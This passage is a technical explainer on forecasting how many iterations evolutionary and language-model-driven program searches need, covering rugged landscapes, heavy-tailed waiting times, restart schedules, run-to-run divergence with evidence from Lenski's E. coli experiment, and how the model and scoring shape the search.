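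That number is a guarantee for the least favourable case, in which only one exact change brings the search closer at each step. The broad peak is much easier to reach. From five steps outside it, about one run in 230 enters the peak before drifting away, usually within a few dozen steps. An operator who abandoned each unsuccessful run after 50 steps and restarted from the same place would need roughly 11,500 steps on average. With the same landscape, generator and starting distance, the expected time can therefore be 11,500 steps if the operator restarts and 10^65 if not.

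Many AI searches have part of this regeneration mechanism. The Darwin Gödel Machine, for example, can return to any agent in its archive. But regeneration also requires one of those agents to be only a few changes from the target, which nobody can check before the target is known.

### Slow climbs to a nearby peak

A search may take a long time to reach even a local optimum, let alone a distant target. Kaznatcheev (2013) showed this in *Complexity of evolutionary equilibria in static fitness landscapes*, using the NK model with *K* = 2, where each part's contribution depends on only two others. On some of these landscapes, every uphill path from certain starting points is exponentially long, so no way of choosing among the available improvements makes the search fast.

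He also proved a broader result that covers populations, recombination and large mutations. If some problems of finding a local optimum cannot be solved in polynomial time, which is a standard assumption in complexity theory, then no polynomial-time method can find a local peak on every NK landscape with *K* = 2.

A search can be slow even when there is only one local optimum. For example, the eight strings of three bits can be ordered so that each differs from the next in one bit: 000, 001, 011, 010, 110, 111, 101, 100. If a string's score is its place in this list, the only local optimum is 100, which a search can reach from 000 by changing one bit. But a search that always takes the smallest available improvement visits all eight strings. With 20 bits, the same construction gives a path of 1,048,575 steps, even though a one-step path exists.

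Trying bits at random avoids this trap. At any moment, one leading bit is still worth flipping. A random try picks it with probability 1/20, and once flipped it never changes again, so the search needs at most 20 × 20 = 400 iterations on average.

Kaznatcheev adapted a theorem about the simplex method, a standard optimisation technique, to show that even a search that chooses at random among improvements is slow on some single-peaked landscapes. The expected number of steps grows roughly as *e* raised to a constant times the cube root of *n*, the number of parts, although the peak can be reached from any start in fewer than *n* steps. If the constant were 1, the search would take about 22,000 steps on average for 1,000 parts and about 10^43 for a million.

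In all these slow landscapes, whether a change to one part helps depends on the state of other parts. A search may therefore have to make a change, use it to reach something better and later undo it. Kaznatcheev calls a landscape smooth only if it has no such dependence, and every uphill path on a smooth landscape takes at most *n* steps, where *n* is the number of parts.

These landscapes are worst cases that a mathematician constructed to be slow. Kaznatcheev chose them because studying average cases requires assuming a distribution of landscapes, and biologists have little evidence for any particular one. When he wrote, the largest completely measured biological landscape had six positions. This lack of evidence is a fair reason to distrust the averages, but it doesn't show that worst cases are common.

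Simulations on random landscapes suggest that long uphill walks are rare. In *Simulating short- and long-term evolutionary dynamics on rugged landscapes*, Trujillo, Banse and Beslon (2021) ran 100 uphill walks from one starting point on an NK landscape with *N* = 50 and *K* = 20. When each step could change only one bit, every walk stopped at a local peak within 1,000 steps. This agrees with the short walks on fully random landscapes described earlier, although it comes from only one landscape and one starting point.

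The evidence on the other side is weaker. Strimbu (2019), in *Simulating Evolution on Fitness Landscapes represented by Valued Constraint Satisfaction Problems*, simulated a single-peaked landscape on which a search that always takes the best available improvement was already known to be slow. His results suggest that more realistic evolution may also be slow there. He also points to a laboratory population of *E. coli* bacteria that was still improving after 50,000 generations in a constant environment. Either a very long climb or a series of rare beneficial mutations would explain that.

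For a typical problem, a forecaster should expect a search to reach some local optimum fairly soon and to spend most of its time getting from there to the target. Kaznatcheev's results mainly show that knowing a problem has few interactions, or only one peak, is not enough to put a useful upper limit on the search time. The objection that a result describes only the worst case applies less to Chatterjee and colleagues, because their broad peak is a simple, symmetrical landscape and their result for scattered targets holds for nearly all random placements. The assumption to question in their work is that a search has no guidance far from the target.

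### Stasis and bursts

After early gains, a search's best score so far often stays flat for a long time and then rises suddenly. In *The Evolutionary Unfolding of Complexity*, Crutchfield and van Nimwegen (1999) explain how this can happen without any local optimum. In their example, a 30-bit string is divided into three blocks of ten bits and scores one point for each completely correct block. Only one string scores 3. Another 3,069 score 2, about 3.14 million score 1, and the rest of the roughly one billion strings score 0.

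Crutchfield and van Nimwegen ran a population of 250 strings on this landscape. A string with a score of 1 appeared around generation 20, a score of 2 around generation 60 and the full score around generation 170, so the waits were about 20, 40 and 110 generations. The strings kept changing while the score was constant, because mutations in the unfinished blocks didn't affect it. The population drifted across each plateau until one string found what the researchers call a portal, a rare exit to a better region.

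A flat curve can therefore mean that a search is stuck, or that it is still exploring and may improve at any time. An operator can get some idea of which by checking whether the best candidates are still changing. A search that has produced only copies of one program for a thousand iterations is probably less likely to improve than one that has produced a thousand different programs with the same score.

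A flat period may continue after a better candidate appears, because the population can lose that candidate before it has many descendants. *Metastable Evolutionary Dynamics* calculates the average wait as *g*/*π*, where *g* is the average number of generations until a better candidate appears and *π* is the chance that it spreads. If one appears every 50 generations on average and half die out, the average wait is 100 generations. A search program that always saves its best candidate has *π* = 1 if the scores are accurate.

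The waits can be much more uneven than in the three-block example. Trujillo and colleagues repeated their 100 walks with a second kind of mutation, which reverses a segment of the string and flips all its bits. This accounted for 10% of mutations. They describe one walk in detail:

- Single-bit changes improved the score until step 66.
- Nothing happened until step 789, when a reversal helped, followed by one more single-bit improvement at step 899.
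- Nothing happened for the next 27,836 steps.
- At step 28,735 another reversal started a burst of improvements, which raised the score by more than the first 66 steps had.
- A further reversal at step 36,073 led to more improvements.

At step 10,000, a forecaster with only the score curve would have seen a run that improved for 899 steps and then stopped improving for ten times as long. They would reasonably have concluded that it was finished. Some of the other walks were finished, and stayed at their local peaks up to the limit of 200,000 steps. Trujillo and colleagues chose this walk to illustrate bursts, so it shows that a search can improve again after a long stall, but not how often that happens.

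Long periods without improvement need no special cause. *Evolution in the weak-mutation limit* (Bakhtin, Katsnelson and colleagues, 2021) analyses a large population in which mutations are rare. The wait for a beneficial mutation is of order 1/(*kλN*), where *k* is the number of beneficial mutations available, *λ* the rate of each and *N* the population size. The new type then takes over in a time of order ln *N*/*s*, where *s* is its fitness advantage. With a million individuals, *λ* = 10^−10, *k* = 1 and *s* = 0.1, the wait is about 10,000 units of time and the takeover about 140, so waiting takes up nearly 99% of the total. When *k* falls from 10 to 1, the wait becomes ten times as long, which is one reason a search slows down as it runs out of easy improvements.

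### Heavy tails

Some waiting times have a heavy-tailed distribution, meaning that a few very long waits dominate the average. Krug found such a distribution in *Tempo and mode in quasispecies evolution*, using a model of a very large population that mutates and competes on a fully random fitness landscape. He generated 500,000 landscapes of 10-bit strings and recorded the time *T* until the best string became the most common.

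Jain and Krug's *Evolutionary trajectories in rugged fitness landscapes* reduces the same process to a race. Strings that need more mutations start further behind, but fitter strings grow faster. If a string starts four mutations further back and has a growth advantage of 0.5, it takes the lead after 4/0.5 = 8 steps. With an advantage of 0.01, it needs 400 steps. The last overtaking therefore takes about *a*/*ε* steps, where *a* depends on the early part of the race and *ε* is the gap in fitness between the best string and its closest rival.

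On a random landscape *ε* is sometimes very small. If *g*(0) is the probability density of the gap at zero, then for large *t*

P(*T* > *t*) = P(*ε* < *a*/*t*) ≈ *a* × *g*(0)/*t*.

A wait ten times as long is only ten times as rare. In the version with exponentially distributed fitness values, the most common time was about 7 steps, but the tail followed this rule over roughly a hundredfold range of times. If the rule held for arbitrarily long times, the mean would be infinite. To check that near-ties cause the long waits, Krug removed them by raising the best string's fitness by 1 on 50,000 landscapes, and the heavy tail disappeared.

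He also compared the process with jumping to random strings. Random jumps are usually much slower, taking about 1,000 steps on average to find the best of 1,024 strings. But with random jumps, the probability of a very long search falls exponentially with its length, and the mean is finite. A search that is faster in nearly every case can therefore still take longer on average.

Longer strings make long waits more common. *Punctuated evolution for the quasispecies model* used 100,000 landscapes and found that *a* grows roughly as the string length to the power 1.7, so doubling the length makes very long waits about three times as common.

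Krug's model doesn't carry over directly to software, because a program that compares two exact scores can pick the better one immediately, however small the gap *ε* between them. Near-ties do slow the search when scores are noisy, because telling two candidates apart then takes a number of evaluations proportional to 1/*ε*². By the same reasoning, the tail falls only as 1/√*t*, even more slowly than in Krug's model.

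### Uncertainty about the success rate

A heavy tail can also arise in the simplest search, where every iteration has the same chance of success, if the forecaster doesn't know what that chance is. Call it *r*. For small *r*, the chance of still waiting after *t* iterations is close to *e*^(−*rt*). Suppose that a gamma distribution describes the uncertainty about *r*. This is a flexible distribution for positive quantities, with a density proportional to *r*^(*a*−1) *e*^(−*br*) and a mean of *a*/*b* (this *a* has nothing to do with Krug's). Averaging over *r* gives

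P(*T* > *t*) = ∫ *e*^(−*rt*) × [*b*^*a* *r*^(*a*−1) *e*^(−*br*)/Γ(*a*)] d*r* = (*b*/(*b* + *t*))^*a* = (1 + *t*/*b*)^(−*a*).

The integral is easy because multiplying by *e*^(−*rt*) only changes *b* to *b* + *t* in the exponent. The table compares four forecasts that all have a mean *r* of 1/1000, with increasing uncertainty about *r*.

| Uncertainty about *r* | 5th percentile | Median | 95th percentile | Waits over 10,000 | Waits over 100,000 | Mean |
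|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52 | 693 | 2,995 | 0.005% | practically none | 1,000 |
| *a* = 2, *b* = 2,000 | 52 | 828 | 6,900 | 2.8% | 0.04% | 2,000 |
| *a* = 1, *b* = 1,000 | 53 | 1,000 | 19,000 | 9% | 1% | infinite |
| *a* = 1/2, *b* = 500 | 54 | 1,500 | 199,500 | 22% | 7% | infinite |

The 5th percentile hardly changes between the first row and the last, because the chance of an early success depends almost entirely on the average rate. The median only doubles, while the 95th percentile becomes 67 times as large. Two forecasters who agree on the chance of success within the next hundred iterations could therefore still differ greatly on how much time to allow.

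The mean wait is *b*/(*a* − 1) if *a* is greater than 1 and infinite otherwise. With *a* = 1, about 1% of the probability lies on rates below 1 in 100,000 and about 0.1% on rates below 1 in a million. Each tenfold lower range of rates is a tenth as likely but makes the wait ten times as long, so each range adds about the same amount to the mean and the sum grows without limit. Krug's near-ties produce the same tail for the same reason.

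The gamma distribution is only a convenient choice. Any distribution that assigns probability in the same way to rates near zero has the same kind of tail. A firm lower limit on *r* would make the mean finite, but the mean would then depend mostly on that limit, which is usually a guess. For a search like this, the median and a few upper percentiles are more useful than the mean.

### When to restart

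An operator whose run has not yet reached its target can let it continue or start a new one. The better choice depends on how the hazard changes during a run. The hazard is the chance that a run reaches the target at the next iteration, given that it has not yet done so. If the hazard is constant, restarting makes no difference. If it falls, a new run has a better chance than the old one, and if it rises, continuing is better because restarting would lose the progress made so far.

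In the gamma forecast, the hazard after *t* failures is *a*/(*b* + *t*). With *a* = 1 and *b* = 1,000, it starts at 1 in 1,000 and drops to 1 in 10,000 after 9,000 failures. The median remaining wait is then 10,000 iterations, ten times as long as at the start.

A restart can help in this case if the rate differs from run to run, because some runs get into good regions and others into bad ones. The new run then draws a new rate. If all runs share one unknown rate, restarting doesn't help, and the falling hazard reflects only what the forecaster has learned about that rate. Both situations give the same forecast for a single run, so a forecaster can't distinguish them after one long failure.

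When the rate does differ between runs, the gain can be very large. If the operator stops each run after *m* iterations, the expected total is the average length of a run, counting both successes and stopped runs, divided by the chance that a run succeeds:

E[min(*T*, *m*)]/P(*T* ≤ *m*).

With *a* = 1, *b* = 1,000 and *m* = 1,000, a run lasts 693 iterations on average and succeeds half the time, so the expected total is 1,386 iterations. Without restarts, it was infinite. Raising the limit to 10,000 iterations gives an expected total of about 2,640, so the operator doesn't need to find the perfect limit. Regeneration works the same way. A run that starts just outside the broad peak has a good chance of success in its first few dozen steps and almost none afterwards.

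Carla Gomes, Bart Selman and their colleagues found this pattern in practice in the late 1990s. They ran partly randomized solvers on problems such as completing a partly filled Latin square, a grid in which each symbol appears once in every row and column. Many runs on the same problem finished quickly, but others took extremely long, so the run times had heavy tails like those above. A bad early choice could leave a solver searching a huge region that contained no solutions. Frequent restarts removed the heavy tails and made the solvers much faster.

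Restarts lengthen a search when each run needs time to prepare. Suppose a run can't succeed in its first 1,000 iterations, and then has a 1 in 1,000 chance of succeeding per iteration. Without restarts, the search takes 2,000 iterations on average. Restarting after every 2,000 unsuccessful iterations raises the average to about 2,580, and restarting after every 1,500 raises it to about 3,540. If runs are limited to 1,000 iterations, the search never succeeds. Restarts also lengthen searches for targets that need many changes in sequence, such as the AlphaEvolve program that took 15 mutations.

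If the operator knew the distribution of *T*, the best policy would be to stop every run at the same fixed length, or never to stop. Michael Luby, Alistair Sinclair and David Zuckerman worked out in 1993 what to do when the distribution is unknown. Their schedule uses runs of length

1, 1, 2, 1, 1, 2, 4, 1, 1, 2, 1, 1, 2, 4, 8, …

in whatever unit the operator chooses. The first 15 runs consist of eight runs of length 1, four of length 2, two of length 4 and one of length 8, so each length gets the same total time. Whatever the right length is, the schedule spends a reasonable share of its time near it. Luby, Sinclair and Zuckerman proved that the expected total is at most a logarithmic factor worse than the best policy's, and that no schedule chosen without knowledge of the distribution can do fundamentally better.

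The logarithmic factor can still add many iterations. With a unit of 100 iterations, the first 31 runs take 8,000 iterations. On the search that needs 1,000 iterations to climb, only the last of those runs, with 1,600 iterations, is long enough to succeed, and it does so about 45% of the time. A single uninterrupted run of 8,000 iterations would have had a 99.9% chance of succeeding.

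## Why runs that start almost alike end differently

Restarts help when some runs of a search do much better than others. Such differences are common, even between runs with the same model, scoring procedure and starting program. They can come from three sources, and the best response depends on the source.

### Three kinds of sensitivity

Runs can start from different candidates, such as a short hand-written program or a longer one that a model wrote. If the starting candidate matters, the operator can gain by choosing it carefully.

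Runs that begin from the same candidate can also draw different proposals. A language model generates text partly at random, so the same prompt can produce different programs. If this randomness is the only difference between the runs, the operator can only start more of them and hope that some draw better proposals.

Finally, an early accident can reinforce itself. If a run's third proposal happens to score well, the search program shows it to the model as an example, the next proposals resemble it, and the best of those go into later prompts. After a while, nearly all the proposals in the run resemble that early one. In this case, an easy change in the first few iterations could matter more than a large effort later.

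A simple model of reinforcement is an urn with one red and one blue ball. Someone repeatedly draws a ball at random and puts it back with another of the same colour. The share of red balls eventually settles at a level that varies from run to run, with every level from 0 to 100% equally likely. The first draw moves the expected final share from 50% to either 67% or 33%. If the urn is about evenly split by the hundredth draw, that draw moves the expected final share by only half a percentage point. By contrast, the share of heads in fair coin tosses always approaches 50%, so the first toss has no lasting influence. Starting the urn with 100 balls of each colour weakens the early draws, and the final share then falls between 43% and 57% about 95% of the time. By analogy, a search that begins with a large and varied population should be less affected by early accidents.

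Biologists use "contingency" for more than one of these effects. Blount, Lenski and Losos (2018), in *Contingency and determinism in evolution*, find that it mainly means either unpredictable outcomes from identical starting conditions or dependence on the history that led to an outcome. They treat both as aspects of path dependence, but a forecaster has more reason to distinguish them, because experiments can measure them separately. Repeating a search from one start shows how much the random draws matter, and repeating it from several starts shows how much the start adds to the variation. To test for reinforcement, the operator can save several runs that have reached the same score, launch many copies of each, and check whether copies of the same run end up more alike than copies of different runs.

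Search runs that start from the same program diverge because the proposals are random. The forecaster already knows the starting program to the last character, so no better measurement of it would help. This differs from chaos in the technical sense. A chaotic system follows exact rules, so two copies with exactly the same start stay identical, but a small difference between them grows exponentially. If the difference doubles at every step, an error of one part in a million grows to full size in about 20 steps, and measuring the start a thousand times more precisely delays this by only about ten steps.

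### Why the best score does not determine what comes next

A forecaster who watches a run usually sees its best-so-far curve. It would be convenient if the current best score, *B*(*t*), contained everything relevant to the run's future. Mathematicians call such a process Markov:

P(*B*(*t*+1) | *B*(*t*), *B*(*t*−1), …, *B*(0)) = P(*B*(*t*+1) | *B*(*t*)).

In words, once the current value is known, earlier values don't improve the prediction. Ellis and Castro (2026), in *Don't gamble, GAMBLe*, prove that the best score is not Markov in a search that meets three assumptions:

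1. Two histories with the same best score can lead to different prompts.
2. Different prompts give the generator different probabilities of producing each candidate.
3. If two such prompts both allow an improvement on the current best, they give different probabilities for the next best score.

The conclusion depends most on the third assumption. Two prompts might change only the mix of bad candidates, and then the best score would behave the same under both.

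The proof has two steps. Take two runs with the same best score *w*, and the same internal settings in the search program, but different earlier candidates. By the first assumption their prompts can differ, by the second their proposals then have different probabilities, and by the third so does their next best score. The current best score is therefore not enough to predict the next one. For the second step, compare a run that improved from *s* to *w* at iteration 1 with a run that made the same improvement at iteration 2. Their best scores are

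*s*, *w*, *w* and *s*, *s*, *w*.

Both are now at *w*, but their histories differ, and so do their chances at iteration 3. Earlier scores help predict the next one even when the current score is known, so the scores don't follow a Markov process.

The three assumptions don't quite guarantee the second step, because many different histories fit each sequence of scores. The effects of those histories could average out to the same probabilities, though that would be a strange coincidence in a real search.

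The theorem's assumptions are easy to meet. In the simplest search method that Ellis and Castro tested, the prompt contains the best program, four others drawn at random from the ten best, and up to three recent attempts. In one of their runs, 53 programs shared a score of 63.78, so the same best score could come with many different prompts. The theorem doesn't apply if the prompt never changes. The proposals are then independent, as in the constant-chance case. It also doesn't apply if the prompt changes only with the best score.

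The theorem also doesn't give the size of the effect, which could be negligible or very large. Suppose two runs have both been at a score of 44 for some time. The first has collected programs that the model has a 1 in 20 chance of improving at each iteration. For the second run's programs, the chance is 1 in 1,000. Over the next 30 iterations, the first run has a 79% chance of improving and the second a 3% chance. A forecaster who can't tell which run they are looking at, and considers both equally likely, would give a 41% chance of improvement, which is far off for either run. If the run doesn't improve in those 30 iterations, there is still an 18% chance that it is the first run.

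Looking at the whole curve instead of its latest value helps a little, since the proof relies on information in earlier scores. But two runs can produce identical curves from different programs, so a single curve can't show which basin a run is in. Ellis and Castro conclude that a forecaster needs independent repetitions to learn how final scores are distributed, or how close a search is to its ceiling. Reading the candidates may also help, because the full history and the search program's internal state together determine the probabilities of the next step. But that history grows at every iteration, and many standard guarantees on how fast a search converges assume a description of fixed size.

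### Two clusters and an average that fits neither

Ellis and Castro also ran more than 760 searches, totaling over 46,000 iterations. They combined 12 generators with three search methods on three hard problems from a competitive-programming benchmark. Each run had a budget of 60 iterations, and each combination got at least five runs. When a gap of more than 15 points split a combination's final scores into clusters, they added runs until each cluster had at least three.

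One of the three problems was to pack up to 10,000 polyominoes, shapes made of joined squares, into the smallest possible rectangle. For several generators, the scores clustered at a few levels, although they could have varied smoothly because the evaluator gave more points for denser packings. Ellis and Castro give the example of clusters at 44 and 72, where no run scored close to the mean of 58.

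If the runs split evenly between those clusters, about half of them reach a target of 50, and the same half reach 65. A forecaster who fitted a bell curve with the same mean and spread would give a 72% chance of reaching 50 and a 31% chance of reaching 65. More runs would give a more precise estimate of the mean of 58 but would not correct either forecast.

Other combinations split even more sharply. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a Google model, scored above zero in 4 of 20 runs, but those successes reached scores above 66. GPT-5.4, from OpenAI, scored zero in 8 of 11 runs with one of the search methods. A handful of pilot runs can easily miss such a pattern. If one run in five ends in a second cluster, there is about a one in three chance that none of five pilot runs will end there. The data are also a poor guide to how common a rare cluster is, because the rule for adding runs stops once a cluster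 has three members, which tends to overstate its share.

These clusters show that random draws alone can separate runs with the same start. Whether early accidents commit a run to its cluster is less clear. Suppose every run quickly reaches 44 and then has a constant 1.15% chance per iteration of jumping to 72. After about 60 iterations at 44, half the runs will have jumped, which gives the same two clusters without any reinforcement. The runs stopped too soon to distinguish these explanations. In another 60 iterations, half the runs still at 44 would jump if the chance were constant, but few would if they had committed to that level.

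Ellis and Castro write that the clusters suggest early variation can commit a run to a particular path. If so, they write, choosing the first candidates well might matter as much as choosing the model or the search method, but they leave this question open. The theorem doesn't settle it either, because the starting material influences a run only while the prompts still carry information from it, and that influence weakens once better candidates replace the early ones.

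### Replaying evolution from saved points

Biologists have also had to choose between a long wait and a dependence on history as explanations, and they tested them by restarting evolution from saved points. In 1988 Richard Lenski founded twelve initially identical populations of *E. coli* bacteria, which have been evolving in the laboratory ever since. Their growth medium contains a little glucose and about twelve times as much citrate. *E. coli* normally can't feed on citrate when oxygen is present, so most of the potential food went unused. Just before generation 31,500, one population produced a bacterium that could use citrate weakly. Stronger versions became dominant shortly after generation 33,000, and the population grew several-fold. Blount, Lenski and Losos report that none of the other eleven populations had evolved this ability after more than 65,000 generations.

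In *The Evolution of a Key Innovation in an Experimental Population*, Blount (2011) considered two explanations for why only one population evolved the trait. The trait might need an extremely rare mutation that was equally likely at any time, in which case that population got lucky. Or it might depend on earlier mutations, so that the chance of evolving it rose during the experiment. Blount could test which was right because the laboratory had kept frozen samples. If the chance was constant, bacteria from any generation should be equally likely to evolve the trait again.

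Blount found no citrate users among 8.4 trillion cells of the original ancestor, or among 9 trillion cells grown from 60 samples of the first 15,000 generations. Later samples were significantly more likely to produce citrate users. This difference between early and late samples is evidence against pure luck. The ancestor's result alone would have proved little, because a very rare mutation could also explain it.

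The replays also narrowed down when the chance increased. Leon, D'Alton and colleagues (2018), in *Innovation in an E. coli evolution experiment*, note that no sample from before generation 20,000 evolved the trait. By then the population had split into three lineages, and samples from all three succeeded at least occasionally. The lineage that had originally produced the trait did so significantly more often than the others. This suggests at least two increases, one that all three lineages shared and another in the successful lineage. The earlier mutations had made the trait possible on a realistic timescale, but it still evolved extremely rarely, even after months of further evolution.

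Leon and colleagues then inserted the key genetic change directly into bacteria from different generations. In the ancestor, it seemed to raise fitness by about 1%, close to the smallest difference they could detect. In a descendant of the earliest known citrate user that had lost the ability to use citrate, it raised fitness by 2.4%. But it lowered fitness in 11 of 23 other samples, by more than 20% in five of them.

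By their account, the ancestor could have taken the first step toward using citrate, but the step brought so little benefit that bacteria with more useful mutations would have outcompeted any that took it. Some lineages then acquired mutations that made the step harmful. It became useful again only after further mutations, when overall adaptation had slowed enough for a slightly better variant to survive. The sampled bacteria in which the step was harmful had already adapted to the laboratory for thousands of generations, so they were fitter than the ancestor but further from this innovation. A search program that always keeps the highest scorers could likewise raise its scores while moving further from an innovation, without anyone noticing.

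The details are disputed. *Evolution of a cross-feeding interaction following a key innovation* cites work reporting that access to citrate was harmful at first and became slightly beneficial only after the bacteria had adapted to feed on acetate, a waste product of other cells. This conflicts with the 1% benefit in the ancestor, but the evidence for that benefit is weak. In both accounts, earlier mutations changed the value of gaining access to citrate.

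Minnich and Hovde (2025), in *Evolutionary poker lacks a full deck when modelling the LTEE Cit+ phenotype*, question how much can be learned about contingency from the result. Their laboratory had much more quickly obtained bacteria that could use citrate by selecting for them directly. This suggests that the long wait in Lenski's experiment depended partly on how weakly its conditions rewarded the first step. Similarly, if a software search is found to depend strongly on history, that may be true only under the scoring procedure used.

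The bacteria are a single case, and only one of the twelve populations succeeded. But the replays make it possible to separate the effects of luck from those of history, which the packing data do not. An operator can do the same with software, because a saved search is easy to copy, provided the copy includes the full history and the search program's internal state as well as the best candidate.

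### Changing the starting program

*Evolving Inspectable O-RAN Slicing xApps with LLMs* (Dehghan Tarzjani and Krishnamachari, 2026) directly tested how the starting candidate affects a search for mobile network controllers. These controllers divide radio capacity among several services as signal quality and demand change. Every run used the same small language model and a fixed budget of 64 proposals. A search from scratch used 16 proposals for its initial programs and the rest for 12 rounds of four changes. A seeded search also received one of five existing programs at the start. Each configuration had ten runs.

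During the search, a program's score was its worst result over 16 simulated signal patterns. After the search, the final score of each run's chosen program was its average result over 200 new patterns, so the two kinds of score are not directly comparable.

| Starting program | Its search score | Mean final score | Standard deviation of final scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (from scratch) | – | 0.327 | 0.192 |
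| Fixed-threshold rule | −0.048 | 0.529 | 0.219 |
| Short greedy rule | 0.204 | 0.608 | 0.081 |
| Program from prompting alone | 0.297 | 0.436 | 0.104 |
| Hand-written expert rule | 0.541 | 0.677 | 0.045 |
| Winner of an earlier search | 0.678 | 0.712 | 0.007 |

Better starting programs mostly led to better results, but the greedy rule was a clear exception. It scored lower than the program from prompting, yet the runs that started from it finished well ahead. Their average search score rose from 0.204 to 0.564, while the average for runs from the prompted program rose only from 0.297 to 0.394. The gap in final scores is about four standard errors, so it is unlikely to be luck. The reason is unclear because the two programs differ in length (40 lines versus 134), structure and the knowledge they contain. The experiment had only one program of each type, so it doesn't show that short programs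 are better starts in general.

The fixed-threshold rule scored below zero, yet runs that began with it did better on average than runs from scratch. One possible reason is that the rule contains a formula, missing from the prompt, for how much capacity a given signal quality provides. A starting program can therefore be useful for information that its score doesn't reflect. But with ten runs in each group and such widely spread results, the difference is only suggestive.

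The random draws mattered about as much as the choice of starting program. Across the five seeded configurations, the variance between the averages is about 0.011, after allowing for the noise in ten runs, and the average variance among runs with the same start is about 0.013. These figures depend on the programs chosen, which ranged from very poor to very good. Runs from the best starts also varied much less. Those from the earlier winner ended alike because their search scores barely changed, from 0.678 to an average of 0.681. The comparison also favours that program, because the 64 proposals don't include the ones that produced it.

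The starting program can greatly change a run's chance of reaching a given score. If final scores roughly followed a bell curve, about 18% of runs from scratch would reach 0.5, compared with 91% of runs from the greedy rule. An estimate based on one starting program therefore needs checking before it is used to forecast runs from another.

### Where language models drift without selection

How long a starting program influences a run depends partly on how far the generator moves away from it. In *Mutation Without Variation*, Gurkan, Stonedahl and Wilensky (2026) studied this by removing selection. They gave a language model a small program, asked for a changed version, and repeated the request on each new version for 300 steps. They kept every valid program and scored none, so any pattern came from the model and its instructions.

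The programs controlled an agent on a grid and were written in a small language made for the purpose. Gurkan and colleagues counted the different programs each chain visited, and also the different structures, which ignore details such as whether the agent turned left or right. The main experiment combined 50 wordings of the instruction with three starting programs, for 150 chains. The median chain visited about 10 structures in 300 steps, and 87% of chains visited fewer than 20. Chains that instead replaced random parts of a program with random code visited about 143 structures on average, so the small language does not explain the low counts.

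Many chains soon began to repeat themselves. In one example, the model spent most of the 300 steps alternating between the same two programs. New programs typically became rare after the first 50 to 100 steps.

The wording of the instruction had a large and unpredictable effect. Chains from the same starting program visited an average of 140 structures when asked for "exploratory modifications" and 1.7 when asked for "a small mutation", with 30 chains for each wording. Chains given the same instruction had similar counts, so random draws made little difference to how widely a chain explored. The size of the starting program had a modest effect.

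Chains with similar counts can still end with different structures. The counts include the starting program, so a chain that visited only one structure never left the one it began with. If it had started from a different structure, it might have kept that one instead. The start would then completely determine the program's structure, even though chains from every start looked equally repetitive. If a model instead drifts towards the same few structures from every start, the start soon stops mattering.

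Gurkan and colleagues leave open whether selection in a real search would push the model out of these loops or keep rewarding variants of the same structure. They suggest first running a few chains without selection to find an instruction that keeps the model exploring. Their evidence comes from one very small programming language, and their comparison of seven models had only one chain for each model and instruction. One model never left its starting structure in some chains, while another produced a new program at every step.

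### When different runs reach the same result

Many searches are more repeatable than this suggests. In the packing experiment, GPT-OSS-20B, a small open model from OpenAI, finished near 44 with all three search methods, and its scores varied by only about 2%. A forecaster could have predicted its final score from a few runs. But other combinations of model and search method reached 72 or more on the same problem, so close agreement between runs doesn't show that the runs are near the best possible result.

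In evolution experiments, too, identical populations under identical conditions usually change in similar ways, at least to some degree, according to a review by Blount and colleagues. Overall fitness is the most repeatable, while the traits and genes behind it vary more. Populations with longer separate histories are more likely to end up different. An experiment on viruses, *Genotypic but not phenotypic historical contingency revealed by viral experimental evolution*, found an effect of history on their genes but not on the traits it measured.

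Runs diverge when their early steps differ and those steps open up or close off later ones. History can matter even when runs don't diverge. If a second improvement works only after a first, but nearly every run finds the first, those runs follow the same path. *Escherichia coli adaptation under prolonged resource exhaustion* reports that bacterial populations were extremely similar, and that one mutation was often useful only after another.

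A forecast of the time to a target score needs only the score to be repeatable, even if every run reaches it with a different program. The differences matter when the operator uses the winning program for something else. Blount and colleagues note that populations with similar fitness in the environment where they evolved commonly differ more in other environments. Runs whose programs score about the same on the benchmark that guided the search may therefore produce different scores on a new one.

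## How the model, the scoring and the problem statement change the landscape

Besides choosing where a search starts, operators can change its model, scoring procedure or problem statement, sometimes in the middle of a project. Such a change can shorten the search enormously or make no difference, so an iteration count from before the change may no longer apply.

### The effective landscape

Which programs a search can reach in one step depends partly on the model that proposes them, and their scores depend on the evaluator. Ellis and Castro combine the two in what they call an effective landscape. Write *G*(*x* | *c*) for the probability that the generator answers prompt *c* with candidate *x*, and *A*(*x*) for the score the evaluator gives it. For every prompt, the effective landscape gives the chance of each possible score:

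P(score = *s* | *c*) = the sum of *G*(*x* | *c*) over all candidates *x* with *A*(*x*) = *s*.

Suppose the best program so far scores 40 and appears in the prompt. One model has a 10% chance of answering with a program that scores 70, while another has no chance of beating 40. With the same problem, prompt and scoring, only the weaker model faces a barrier. An operator who picks one of the two models at random for each iteration has a 5% chance per iteration of getting past the barrier. That is half as fast as using the better model alone, but it works even if nobody knows which model is better.

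*Evaluating Large Language Models in Scientific Discovery* (2025) compared language models with a simple evolutionary algorithm on an artificial protein-design landscape, where strong interactions between positions create ruggedness. With the same starting populations and settings, the language models beat the simple algorithm by 59.5% to 103.8%, possibly because they can change several interacting positions at once and so face narrower gaps. The differences were smaller on another protein, where several methods were already close to the best possible result.

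How a generator expresses its changes can also matter. *ELMER* (2026) compared two matched versions of one model, one that described changes to a program in plain language and one that wrote them as code. The plain-language version searched more efficiently within a limited budget, but the effect was modest and only just statistically significant.

### Whether more iterations would help

Ellis and Castro define two ceilings to work out what limits a search. The generator ceiling is the highest score the generator has any chance of reaching, whatever the prompt. The system ceiling is the highest score the generator can reach from the prompts the search method builds. Combining these ceilings with the quality of the scoring gives five cases.

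| Limiting case | What is true | Would more iterations help? | What to change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generator | The target is above the generator ceiling | No | The model |
| Search method | The model could reach the target, but the search never builds the right prompts | No | The search method |
| Budget | The target is within reach, but the run is too short | Yes | The number of iterations |
| Evaluator | Better and worse candidates get the same score | Only by luck | The scoring |
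| Saturation | The best score is already close to the system ceiling | Hardly | The model or the method, if the target is higher |

Asking how many more iterations a search needs is useful only when the search is limited by its budget, and whether it is can depend on the target score. In *Evolution or Illusion?*, Oved, Pony and colleagues (2026) ran three search methods on a scheduling task with the same model, 40 times each for 200 iterations. EvoX, which adapts its search strategy during a run, had a best score of 26.256 across its 40 runs after 60 iterations, and no run beat that in the remaining 140. AdaEvolve, which changes its approach when a run stalls, reached 26.788. For a target of 26.5, EvoX therefore looks limited by its search method, although it might still have improved after iteration 200.

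The line between a generator limit and a budget limit is blurred in practice. A language model usually gives some tiny probability to almost any text, so nearly every target is technically below the generator ceiling. But if each iteration takes a minute and has a one-in-a-billion chance of success, the mean wait is about 1,900 years. A forecaster should treat that search as limited by its generator.

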